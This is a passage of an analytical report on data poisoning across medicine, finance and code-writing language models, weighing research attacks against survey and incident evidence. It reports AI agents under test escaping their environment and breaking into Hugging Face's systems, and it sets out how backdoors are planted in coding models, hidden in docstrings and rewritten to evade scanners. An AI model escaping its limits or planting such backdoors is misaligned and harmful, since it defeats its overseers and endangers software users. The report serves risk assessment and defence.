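Hospitals that train a model together through federated learning also share the risk of poisoning. Suppose that 20 hospitals contribute equally and an insider at one of them poisons 10% of its images. The overall poisoning rate is only 0.5%, and the other 19 cannot inspect the images, but all 20 receive the backdoor. If each hospital has a 1% chance of employing such an insider, the chance that at least one of them does is

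$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) analyse this risk in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, using eight imagined attacks. They estimate that a poisoned joint model could go unnoticed for more than a year, partly because privacy laws make it harder to compare patients across hospitals. A hospital that buys a model avoids the risk from other hospitals but takes on a risk from the vendor. In another scenario, one poisoned commercial model affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. These are projections based partly on analogies such as the SolarWinds attack on conventional software, and Abtahi and colleagues state that they are not documented incidents.

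They also claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, which is too broad. In their example, a radiology model trained on a million images, 250 of them poisoned, learns to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Group membership is a poor trigger because the collection would also include clean images of patients in those groups, which would counteract the poison. An artificial mark would work better, but someone would have to add it to each patient's scan.

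### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

Most wrong diagnoses earn nobody any money, but a clinic could profit from insurance fraud if a model exaggerated its patients' illnesses and the insurer paid for unnecessary treatment. Abtahi and colleagues also imagine an insider at an organ-transplant network who alters past records so that a model favors certain hospitals. They have little confidence in this scenario, and no experiment has validated it.

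A drug company might want language models to recommend its product. It would not need a trigger, because every patient who asks about the illness is a potential customer. Experiments by Graf and colleagues on making models favor one company over its rival suggest that such an attack is technically plausible, but a drug company has much more to lose from exposure than an anonymous spammer. Someone who opposes vaccines for ideological reasons may need neither profit nor a high success rate, and false text is cheap to produce.

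A hostile state or a hospital employee with a grievance might poison medical data as an act of sabotage. An outsider might also reach a hospital's records by posing as a patient. In the most unusual scenario, Abtahi and colleagues imagine a group that sends fake patients with scripted symptoms to doctors who use AI to write up their notes. The false histories enter the hospital's records, and other models may later train on them. The researchers estimate that this would cost $50,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent. A saboteur could probably do more damage by spending that money on ransomware.

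### Staging a credit history

Fraudsters have a stronger reason to stage records at banks and lenders. A credit-scoring model learns from past loans, each labeled by whether the borrower repaid it. Outsiders cannot edit these labels, but they can earn a good one by borrowing a small amount and paying it back. This is a form of clean-label poisoning, because the label is correct.

In a simplified model, the lender estimates risk from past borrowers with the same combination of job, district and type of loan. If $D$ of $n$ such borrowers defaulted, and fraudsters add $s$ loans that they repay, the estimated risk falls to

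$$\frac{D}{n+s}.$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 borrowers with a given profile defaulted, and the lender offers large loans only if the risk is at most 5%. Fraudsters would need to take out and repay 100 staged loans under that profile to lower its default rate from 10% to 5%. For a rarer profile, with one default among 10 borrowers, they would need only 10. They could then apply for large loans under the same profile and disappear with the money.

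This plan is slow, and each staged loan requires interest payments and an identity that passes the lender's checks. The lender also sees repayment outcomes only for loans it grants, so the fraudsters must start with a profile it already accepts for small amounts. Once they default on the large loans, those defaults enter the training data and raise the estimated risk for that profile again.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* describes poisoned credit scores only as a possibility. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests evasion on a model of loans between private individuals. Altering the model's inputs reduced its accuracy from 82.6% to 79.5% at worst, but the experiment did not measure the effect of poisoned training data.

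### Frauds that train the fraud detector

The most detailed experiment on poisoning in finance concerns bank transfers. In 2023 Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, used records of about a million transfers at an Italian bank and added artificial frauds to them. Their imagined attacker has malware on the devices of 30 customers and can make transfers in their names. The attack repeats four steps:

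1. The attacker studies each victim's past transfers and drafts frauds that resemble them.
2. The attacker tests the drafts on a home-made detector and lowers the amounts until it accepts them. About nine in ten drafts still fail.
3. The attacker submits the rest. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank blocks that victim's account.
4. The bank records the other transfers as legitimate and includes them when it next retrains. The attacker then tries larger amounts.

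The simulation lasted eight weeks. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector and raised the amounts quickly, while the bank retrained the detector every two weeks.

| Bank's detector | Stolen from 30 victims | Victims the bank protected |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | €264,530 | 71% |
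| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | €65,107 | 91% |
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% |

In these runs, poisoned transfers made up only 0.01 to 0.02% of all transfers. An attacker who knew everything about the detector was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231, although Paladini and colleagues consider such knowledge hardly achievable in practice.

These totals do not show how much poisoning added to the theft, because the attacker controls the accounts from the beginning and would steal some of the money through evasion alone. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made no substantial difference, although it should have helped the attacker if poisoning were responsible for most of the theft. The clearest exception was the neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses.

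The simulation also assumes that the bank protects customers only when its detector flags a transfer, but over eight weeks many victims would notice the missing money and complain. The bank could then relabel those transfers as fraud, which would help the detector catch later ones. The thief would also need money mules to get the cash out, as with any stolen account.

Defenders can prepare for this attack by training the detector on artificial frauds that imitate customers' habits. In some tests this stopped the attack completely, but it increased false alarms by 13 to 83%, depending on the detector.

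### Thin evidence for finance

Researchers name finance as a target of poisoning far more often than they test attacks on it. Paladini and colleagues believed in 2023 that theirs was the first work on poisoning fraud detectors. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a gap in research and practice outside fields such as image processing. In a 2024 review, *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues warn of losses in fraud detection, credit scoring and trading, but they illustrate all 17 of their attacks with a breast cancer dataset.

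Two of the experiments that use financial data tested only simple models. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned loan and health-care data used to train linear regression models, which are much simpler than deep networks. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) also tests a simple model, and its financial data is a small teaching dataset on whether the S&P 500 share index rose or fell.

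### How exposed the two fields are

| | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| What is a corrupted decision worth? | Usually nothing, except to a fraudulent clinic, a seller, a saboteur or an ideologue | Immediate profit from a missed fraud or a bad loan |
| Do outsiders supply training data? | Anyone can write web text, but staff produce most scans and records | Customers and criminals create the transactions, and the bank assigns the labels |
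| How often do the owners retrain? | On the vendor's or developer's schedule, which an attacker may not know | Perhaps every week or two for fraud detection, but loan outcomes take months or years to arrive |
| Who checks? | A doctor can question a scan result, but a patient at home may trust a chatbot | Staff review mainly flagged transfers, and customers may report the rest |

Fraud detection resembles the file filter most closely, because criminals commit the frauds it learns from and profit directly when it fails. But it is harder to poison, since each example requires a stolen account and a theft that nobody reports. Credit scoring is less exposed because the attacker has to wait for loans to mature. In medicine, the most exposed systems are language models that learn from the open web and advise patients directly, especially on rare subjects. Attacking a hospital's own models usually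 requires an insider or a dishonest supplier, and few such people would profit from a wrong diagnosis.

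## How exposed are language models that write code and give advice?

A language model that writes code affects the security of everything the code protects. If a poisoned model suggests weak encryption and a programmer at a bank accepts the suggestion, the flaw stays in the bank's software even if the model's developer later removes the poison. Newer tools also act on their own. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which can open files, change code and run commands inside a company's projects, sometimes before a person has reviewed their actions.

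These models learn largely from public repositories, which are online collections of code that their owners can change at any time. According to *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), there are few barriers to publishing or altering one. Developers often choose repositories by their stars, which work like votes from other users. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) found that 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and that several websites claimed to sell stars.

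### How poison changes a suggestion

An outside attacker can't add a trigger to a programmer's files, so the trigger has to be something the programmer will write anyway. Schuster and colleagues used the lines in which programmers choose a security setting, such as the mode for AES, a standard encryption method that divides data into blocks. In ECB mode, AES encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption and reveal a pattern in the data. The attacker takes ordinary files, inserts lines that choose ECB, and publishes them. A coding model trained on enough of these files will suggest ECB whenever a programmer is about to choose a mode.

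Poisoned code is offset only by clean code that involves the same decision, such as which AES encryption mode to use, and such code can be scarce. Of the 2,800 repositories that Schuster and colleagues used for training, only about 56 (2%) selected an AES mode, so the 800 poisoned files they added probably outnumbered the clean examples.

An attacker can also target one organisation by adding text typical of its files, such as a copyright notice, to the poisoned files. This worked imperfectly on GPT-2, an early language model. With 3,000 poisoned files and 3,000 showing the safe choice, the insecure encryption mode ECB became the first suggestion in about half of the targeted files, but also in 22% of other files.

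### Early experiments, 2020 to 2024

Schuster and colleagues did not try to hide the weak code. They poisoned GPT-2 and Pythia, a coding model with an older design. ECB never became Pythia's first suggestion, but SSLv3, an outdated and insecure protocol for internet connections, did in about 40% of tests. Neither model became less accurate on ordinary code.

A developer can remove poison like this with a scanner, a program that searches code for known weaknesses without running it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran the scanner Semgrep on undisguised poison for one weakness, and Semgrep found every poisoned file. They then moved the poisoned code into docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program, which scanners usually skip. The attack worked about as well as before.

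A search for the exact weak command would still find that poison, so the third version leaves out one word of the command. Each poisoned file replaces the missing word with a random one and repeats the random word in an ordinary line nearby. From many such files, the model learns to copy a word from that line into the command. In a real program, the ordinary line contains the missing word, so the model completes the weak command.

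The attacks were least successful with a command that appeared only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, and most successful with two that appeared 87 and 504 times. Poisoning may therefore work best when it reinforces a habit some programmers already have.

If attackers hide poison in docstrings, developers may strip the docstrings out before training, and a scanner can still catch the weak code when the model suggests it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, avoided both problems by having GPT-4 rewrite the weak code until scanners stopped flagging it, for example by loading a library in an unusual way. The versions they kept passed five scanners, and further rewriting got the code past GPT-4 too. However, the more they disguised the code, the less it resembled the original, which could make a person suspicious.

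| Experiment | Model | Poisoned files | Insecure suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, over 100 million parameters | 800 with ECB, added to 2,800 repositories | ECB came first in 100% of test files, up from 0% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 160 of 80,000 | At least one in ten suggestions was insecure for 42% of prompts (undisguised), 41% (docstrings) or 20% (missing word) |
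| Yan and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 160 of 80,000 | 31 to 46% of all suggestions, for one weakness |

Aghakhani and colleagues count one insecure suggestion in ten as a success, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. For one of their four weaknesses, the original model already met that standard on 12.5% of prompts. The attack in the last row of the table depends on a trigger comment that few programmers would type. But when Yan and colleagues used a line that many web programmers already write as the trigger, 28 to 44% of suggestions were insecure.

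### Larger models and agents

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which led one ranking of open coding models in May 2025. Their trigger is a formatting style that a program called Yapf applies automatically, so a programmer who uses Yapf sets off the backdoor without any help from the attacker.

When real code carried the trigger, the model left out checks on incoming data in 90.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% without the trigger and 3.4% for the original model. With SQL injection, a weakness that lets outsiders send commands to a database, the attack succeeded only 35.3% of the time. The 90.9% and 35.3% rates come from programs chosen for their relevance to the weakness. On randomly chosen programs, the rates were 46.8% and 1%. Instructions to write secure code made almost no difference. The model's score on a standard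 coding test fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, depending on the weakness, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

The attacker in this experiment retrains the model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. Tran and colleagues used about 14,000 to 33,000 training examples for each weakness, roughly half of them poisoned. The results show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do by adding files to public repositories. The pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to that case, and their attack needed far more poisoned data.

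### Three stages of training

Developers of language models use outside data in pretraining, in fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and in training on human preferences. Zhao and colleagues treat each stage as a separate opportunity for attackers to poison the data.

Anyone who publishes text or code can try to get it into a model's pretraining data. The 250-document experiment is good evidence that outsiders could plant a simple behaviour this way, if their documents pass filtering. Poisoned pretraining data can also change a model's advice without any trigger, as the false medical articles did.

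Fine-tuning examples come from employees, contractors, public datasets and sometimes public code. The evidence is strongest for this stage, because both CodeGen experiments and the Qwen experiment used poisoned fine-tuning data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also describes work by Wan and colleagues, who added crafted examples that made a model respond in a chosen way whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

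In preference training, people compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Paid raters can corrupt these comparisons, and so can ordinary users if the developer trains on their feedback. The survey describes research by Shi and colleagues in which a backdoor in the reward model passed into the language model, and *FDI* (2024) presents an attack on code generators through user feedback. But raters can usually only choose between answers the model has already written, so a dishonest rater has few chances to reward ECB if the model almost never suggests it.

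### Small private training sets

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own code, or on its past answers to customers, most outsiders can't add poisoned data to the training set. Anyone who does manage to add some can have a large effect, and as in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, adding clean data gives little protection. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the undisguised attack's success rate fell only from 42% to 36%, and the missing-word version's rate hardly changed.

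Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 examples, and 50 poisoned ones are enough to compromise it. A contractor who writes 5% of the examples supplies 100, which is more than enough. An outsider could easily publish 50 poisoned examples on the web, but wouldn't know whether any developer had used them. The company's own examples are usually the last the model trains on, so no later training weakens their effect.

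The company has an advantage because it can read everything. At one minute each, one person could read 2,000 examples in about 33 hours, while 80,000 files would take about eight months of full-time work. Reading them helps only if the reader can recognise the poison, which is harder when the weak code looks like an ordinary mistake.

Even a few poisoned files can spoil a dataset that the company trusts. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by removing some of its neurons and training it on 10,000 clean files. After three passes through the files, the undisguised attack's success rate had fallen from 80% to 70%. When they put ten poisoned files among the 10,000, the rate stayed at 80%. None of these coding experiments used a training set of only a few thousand files, so any estimate of the risk to a company with that little code is an extrapolation.

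### Filters, later training and code review

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) argues that data cleaning easily defeats poisoning and that an attacker cannot change the planted behaviour afterwards. The paper promotes a rival attack, which works through a compromised browser or user account, so stressing these weaknesses helps its case. Its claim about cleaning is right for crude poison, which scanners catch. Removing near-duplicates would also have weakened the attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, which used 160 files that were variations on only ten originals, though an attacker could make the copies less alike.

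However, filters do not keep all harmful material out of a model's answers. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that commercial models sometimes put the addresses of scam websites into code in response to ordinary programming requests. One user lost $2,500 after ChatGPT wrote code that sent his cryptocurrency wallet's key to such a site. The models could have picked up the addresses from web pages that scammers wrote for human victims, so these cases are not evidence of deliberate poisoning.

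Further training on clean data has had mixed results. Schuster and colleagues removed 80% of the neurons in GPT-2's last layer and retrained the model on clean code. It stopped giving ECB as its first suggestion, but its accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues removed only 4% of neurons, and their undisguised attack still worked 55% of the time after ten passes through clean data. Tran and colleagues further trained a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 secure programs, but the backdoor that made it leave out input checks still worked 97.8% of the time.

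Testing often misses such flaws, because a program that uses ECB still encrypts and decrypts correctly. Human review isn't reliable either. In a user study in *Beware EviLLM*, many participants accepted vulnerable code. Scanners can help here too. Tran and colleagues used the scanner CodeQL to decide whether their attack had worked, so a company that ran CodeQL on its generated code would catch the same flaws. They report that another tool, CodeShield, did not stop the attack.

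Advice is harder to check than code. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a coding model to recommend the company's own software over a rival's. The recommended code might be secure, in which case a security scanner would not flag it.

Poor code is also common without any attacker. Before the poisoning, ECB was among GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file, and two of the three real projects that Schuster and colleagues examined already misused encryption. To see what poisoning adds, suppose that programmers request $N$ pieces of code, that a share $s$ of the suggestions are weak, that programmers accept a share $a$ of those, and that review misses a share $m$. The number of flaws that reach the finished software is

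$$N \times s \times a \times m.$$

If Yapf users make 1,000 requests, programmers accept 30% of weak suggestions, and reviewers miss half of those, the original model would leave about 5 flaws and the poisoned one about 136. These estimates use the rates Tran and colleagues measured for missing input checks. The attacker also knows which flaw to look for, but still has to find the software that contains it.

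Someone who wants to plant bad code has quicker methods than poisoning training data. Some coding tools look up existing code while in use, and *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes vulnerable code for such a tool to find. The attacker has to wait until the code is in the tool's collection, but doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model on it.

### Value, access, retraining and checks

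Poisoning a model to suggest insecure code is most useful to someone who wants to break into a particular company and can tell which software that company produces. An ordinary criminal can often find existing flaws more easily. Poisoned advice is more useful to sellers and propagandists, who benefit whenever a user believes it.

Outsiders write much of the public code and text used to pretrain language models, and few other security-sensitive systems depend so heavily on data from strangers. Private fine-tuning sets are harder to tamper with, but contractors have easier access to them, as do customers when the company trains on their messages.

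A new version of a language model may lose an old backdoor or be trained on new poisoned data, as with the commercial models that armies adopt. Either way, flaws in code that programmers have already accepted from the model remain in their software.

Checks are strongest when a programmer reads, scans and tests each suggestion. They are much weaker when an agent runs its own code immediately, or when someone asks for advice on a subject they cannot judge. Coding models are about as open to outsiders as the file filter, but a successful attack on them benefits the attacker less directly. The most exposed systems are agents that can run commands without approval and are built on a model from an unknown publisher.

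## Have deployed systems been poisoned?

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in experiments. The evidence from deployed systems comes from a few surveys and a handful of public incidents, most of which leave it unclear whether anyone trained a model on corrupted data. For example, spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter and someone flooded VirusTotal with doctored files, but no published account shows that a model got worse as a result.

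### What practitioners have seen

The most informative survey is *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, for which Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. The researchers then asked what had happened, and most of the replies did not describe attacks on a model.

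| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific | 9 |

One of the two poisoning replies mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described a partner company's employees who labeled training data. They felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. This took no technical skill. The labelers wanted to keep their jobs, not get past a security system, and that motive is easy to miss when thinking about thieves and spies. The reply leaves out what the models were for, how many labels were wrong and how the company found out.

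It can be hard to tell an attack from an accident. Two of the three evasion replies concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a respondent described an incident that resembled poisoning. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware was so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the deployed product. Another respondent had seen poisoning during a penetration test, a mock attack that an organisation commissions against itself, so that case shows a weakness but not a real attacker.

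Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. If they were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between about 0.2% and 5%. But the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and online communities, and as many as 35 were academics without industry experience. Grosse and colleagues say this may make attacks look rarer than they are.

### Why many practitioners dismiss the threat

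About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. The researchers also asked them to explain in their own words why poisoning did or did not matter to them. These were the reasons for dismissing it, sorted by the researchers into categories:

- Outsiders have no access to the training data (14 mentions).
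- Poisoning is not relevant to the way the organisation uses AI (9). One respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself.
- No attacker would bother (8).
- People check the data (5), or some other defense is in place (5).
- The attack is hard to carry out (3).

The most common reason is a good one when the attacker is an outsider, but it doesn't apply to the labelers, whose job gave them access. Their case also contradicts the belief that nobody would bother. In ten replies, however, respondents called poisoning relevant to their own application. One of them uses AI for security and considered tampering with training data among the best ways for attackers to get past it.

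An organisation's field did not predict whether it had experienced an attack, nor did its size or how far it had got with using AI. The result for field is weak evidence for or against the idea that some fields are much more exposed to poisoning than others, because the researchers could compare only two fields with the rest of the sample, healthcare (18 respondents) and IT security (15). At the overall rate of 17.3%, about three people in each group would report an attack, so even a doubled rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison also counted every kind of circumvention, including theft of computing power.

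### A much higher figure

A newer and larger survey suggests that poisoning is common. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning, 18 times the share in the 2022 survey.

Some of the gap may be real, because organisations used AI far more in 2025 than in 2022. The two groups of respondents also differ. A security manager may know about incidents in other departments that an engineer has not heard of, but may be less able to tell whether poisoned data caused them.

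Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* describes poisoning as the work of attackers who "seek to interfere" with training data, which would include failed attempts. Some respondents may also have counted as poisoning false material that a chatbot found on the web, even though a company that only uses someone else's chatbot has no training data of its own to poison.

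In the older survey, only one in twelve of the people who said yes described poisoning when asked a follow-up question. If the same were true of the newer survey, its 26% would shrink to about 2%. This is only an illustration, since the older question covered attacks of every kind, but a bigger sample does not correct for people who misunderstand the question. ISMS.online, which commissioned the newer survey, sells a compliance platform and benefits if companies worry about such attacks. The 26% is better evidence of what security managers believe than of how many models have been poisoned.

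Counting published incidents avoids some of these problems but produces very small numbers. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many happened because organisations had neglected ordinary security and privacy practices. The published reports gave too little detail about the companies and their systems for the researchers to study the attackers' motives properly. Counts also depend on what each collector calls an attack. A shared classification, such as the one in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), could reduce this problem.

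### Tay

The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Twitter users had deliberately provoked this, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. It is less clear that these users corrupted any training data.

Some of Tay's worst posts were sentences that users had told it to repeat. Repeating a sentence does not change a model, so those posts are not evidence of poisoning. Other posts seemed to reflect earlier conversations. If Tay stored users' phrases and learned from them, the users did corrupt its training data. Microsoft's apology did not explain the mechanism, so the usual description of Tay as a poisoned model is plausible but unproven.

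Even if the account of Tay's poisoning is correct, we can learn little from it about the threat to security systems. The chatbot protected nothing, and the users wanted everyone to see what they had done, whereas someone who plants a backdoor in a malware detector wants it to go unnoticed. Tay is mainly relevant to systems that learn quickly from anyone who talks to them.

### The Pravda network

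The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. In follow-up research, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

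Those citations do not show that developers trained their models on the network's articles. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a chatbot that links to an article most likely found it that way. If so, the developer can block the websites, and the next answer will not draw on them. If the model learned the claims in training, it can repeat them even when it cannot search, and blocking the websites will not help until the developer retrains or repairs the model.

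Researchers could separate the two explanations by turning off the search function and asking the model about false claims that the network published before the model's training data ended. They would also need a baseline, because a model may agree with a plausible falsehood it has never seen. If the model accepted 12% of the network's claims and 10% of similar claims that the researchers had invented and never published, training on the network's articles would explain only about two percentage points.

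Even that difference might have another cause, because the model could have learned the same claim from state media, other people's posts or a fact-checker who quoted it. The test would work best with claims that appeared only on the network's own sites, but there may be few of these.

Some of the articles quite possibly entered training data. A website's owner controls the whole page, whereas the attacker that Graf and colleagues imagined needed a comment section. But developers can exclude known propaganda sites. The evidence so far supports an attempt to influence chatbots, with some success through search, but it does not establish that articles in the training data changed any model's answers.

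### Protest poisoning

Opponents of AI are unusually open about wanting to poison models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose supporters hope to make chatbots so unreliable that companies stop collecting creative work without permission. Some want to flood the web with misleading AI-written text, and others discuss uploading corrupted information in the hope that future models will learn from it. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are almost invisible to people but make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from.

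TechRadar gives no example of a deployed model that these efforts have damaged. It points out that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a single Wikipedia paragraph suggests.

The protesters' aim is also difficult. They want to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data matters for that kind of attack. LLaMA 2, the model in the medical example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. To supply even 0.1% of that, protesters would need 2 billion tokens, or 2 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, and all of them would have to get through the filters. Newer models train on more text, so the same share would require more pages.

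An artist who wants only to stop a model from imitating her own style has a better chance. Few pictures in that style exist, so her altered ones could make up a large share of the model's training examples of it. But this protects only new work, since developers may already have unaltered copies of everything she posted earlier.

TechRadar also warns that the damage could spread to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. This could happen if those organisations train on the same web pages, but the article describes no case where it has.

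### Did the intruders at Hugging Face alter any datasets?

Hugging Face hosts datasets and models that developers worldwide download, so an intruder who altered them could poison many systems at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

Neither of Hugging Face's main accounts of the intrusion reports that the agents altered a dataset. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later, more detailed timeline, which names five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The datasets'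 names and files suggested a connection to the test the agents were taking. The company reported no effect on any other customer's datasets or models.

The agents used a dataset to attack the software that processes datasets, so they did not need anyone to train a model on the files. They prepared a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run their commands, and they used other datasets of their own to carry information out.

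The agents may have been able to change data as well as access it. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post based on a close reading of the incident reports, that the agents gained write access to some internal systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software release, and no changes made to its databases from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that such findings cover only the records investigators could check.

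The apparent motive makes tampering less likely. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the test's solutions, and an intruder who wants to read an answer has no reason to alter it. The incident is not a known case of data poisoning, but it shows that an intruder can gain deep access to the systems of a company where many developers get their training data.

### The sceptical case

Cases may be scarce because poisoning is rarely worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use the simplest method that works, and the public cases fit this well. Twitter users typed abuse, spammers pressed a button and labelers did their work badly, and none of them needed to calculate how this would affect training. These examples give more reason to doubt the threat from the elaborate attacks in research papers than the threat from poisoning in general, because corrupting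 a label can be very simple.

Attackers may also lack the access they need. In the later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.7% said that outsiders could reach both their training data and the inputs their model receives in use, as a backdoor normally requires. The researchers suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. But they warn that respondents could report only the routes they knew about, and a poisoned public dataset or downloaded model is easy to overlook.

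Shejwalkar and colleagues made a similar case in 2022 for federated learning. They argued that experiments had given attackers control of an unrealistically large share of the participating devices, and that untargeted poisoning does little harm in realistic conditions, even against simple defenses. A simplified example shows why the share matters so much. Suppose that a server averages the changes from 10,000 phones and limits each phone's change to a size of 1. Ten hostile phones can then move the average by at most

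$$\frac{10 \times 1}{10{,}000} = 0.001.$$

If an experiment assumes 2,000 hostile phones, they can move it by 0.2, 200 times as far. The argument is persuasive for a network of millions of phones but weaker for 20 hospitals that share a model, where a single hostile member is 5% of the total. It also does not rule out backdoors, which clean data do little to counteract.

### Would anyone notice?

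The usual reply to the sceptics is that successful poisoning is meant to go unnoticed. A backdoored filter passes ordinary tests, and when it lets a virus through, its owners will probably assume it made a normal mistake. Few people know to look for another cause. In the 2022 survey, only 29% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues later asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers spread so widely around 50 that the researchers left the question out of their analysis, and many respondents may have been guessing.

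The strength of this reply depends on how often a successful backdoor becomes public. Call that chance $q$, and suppose that attackers have planted $N$ backdoors. If each comes to light independently of the others, the chance that all of them remain secret is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

If the chance $q$ that a backdoor becomes public is 50%, five backdoors would all remain secret only about 3% of the time, so the absence of public cases would suggest that there are very few. If $q$ is 1%, even 300 backdoors would all remain secret about 5% of the time, so the absence of public cases would rule out very little. Nobody has measured $q$, so we cannot conclude from the public record that backdoors are rare.

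The lack of reports cannot show that successful backdoors are common either. If there were none, there would also be no reports, whatever the value of $q$. There is also weak evidence against a large hidden number. If many attacks went unreported because people didn't know about them, people who know about such attacks should report more of them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 40 respondents who knew about them did not report significantly more circumventions than the other 99, although the sample was small and the question covered other attacks too. The TrojAI program's search of public models also found no coordinated attack, though its detectors struggled with large models.

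Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the lack of untargeted attacks, because a model's owners are likely to notice the damage, even if they blame a technical fault or keep the incident quiet.

A backdoor becomes harder to hide each time someone uses it. A gang that sends hundreds of viruses past the same filter leaves hundreds of infected computers, and an investigator who compares the files may find the odd string they share. A spy who uses a backdoor once, to enter one laboratory, leaves much less to find. The argument from secrecy is therefore more convincing for states that save a backdoor for one important occasion than for criminals who would need to use it every week.

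## Can defences and rules remove the incentive?

Defences don't have to stop every attack to make poisoning unprofitable, as the earlier calculation for a gang attacking the file filter showed. A defender can make it harder to get poison into the data, keep the model from learning from it, or stop the attacker from exploiting what the model has learned. All of these take money or time, or make the model less accurate.

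### Keeping poison out

Several image datasets now publish hashes, which stop the buyer of an expired domain from swapping a picture and take very little computing to check. But the check also rejects pictures that their owners have only resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time. It also gives no protection if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers computed its hash.

A delay helps against edits that other people soon undo. Wikipedia's copying program could take the latest version of each article to have lasted a full day, which would give editors a day to catch an attacker's change but would also delay genuine corrections by a day. A delay doesn't help against a comment on an abandoned blog, because nobody will remove it.

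Records of origin show who supplied each training example and when. A company can use them to discard everything from a supplier it no longer trusts and retrain the model without it, though they cannot prove that a supplier is honest. They also make it easier to trace the attacker, which raises the expected punishment.

A company can guard against dishonest labelers by having two people label each example independently. If 1% of labelers are corrupt and the company pairs them at random, both members of a pair are corrupt only 0.01% of the time. This doubles the cost of labeling and doesn't stop clean-label poison.

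These measures work best for organisations that can choose their data. A maker of malware detectors can't refuse files from strangers, so it has to check the files it receives for poisoned ones.

### Comparing new data with verified examples

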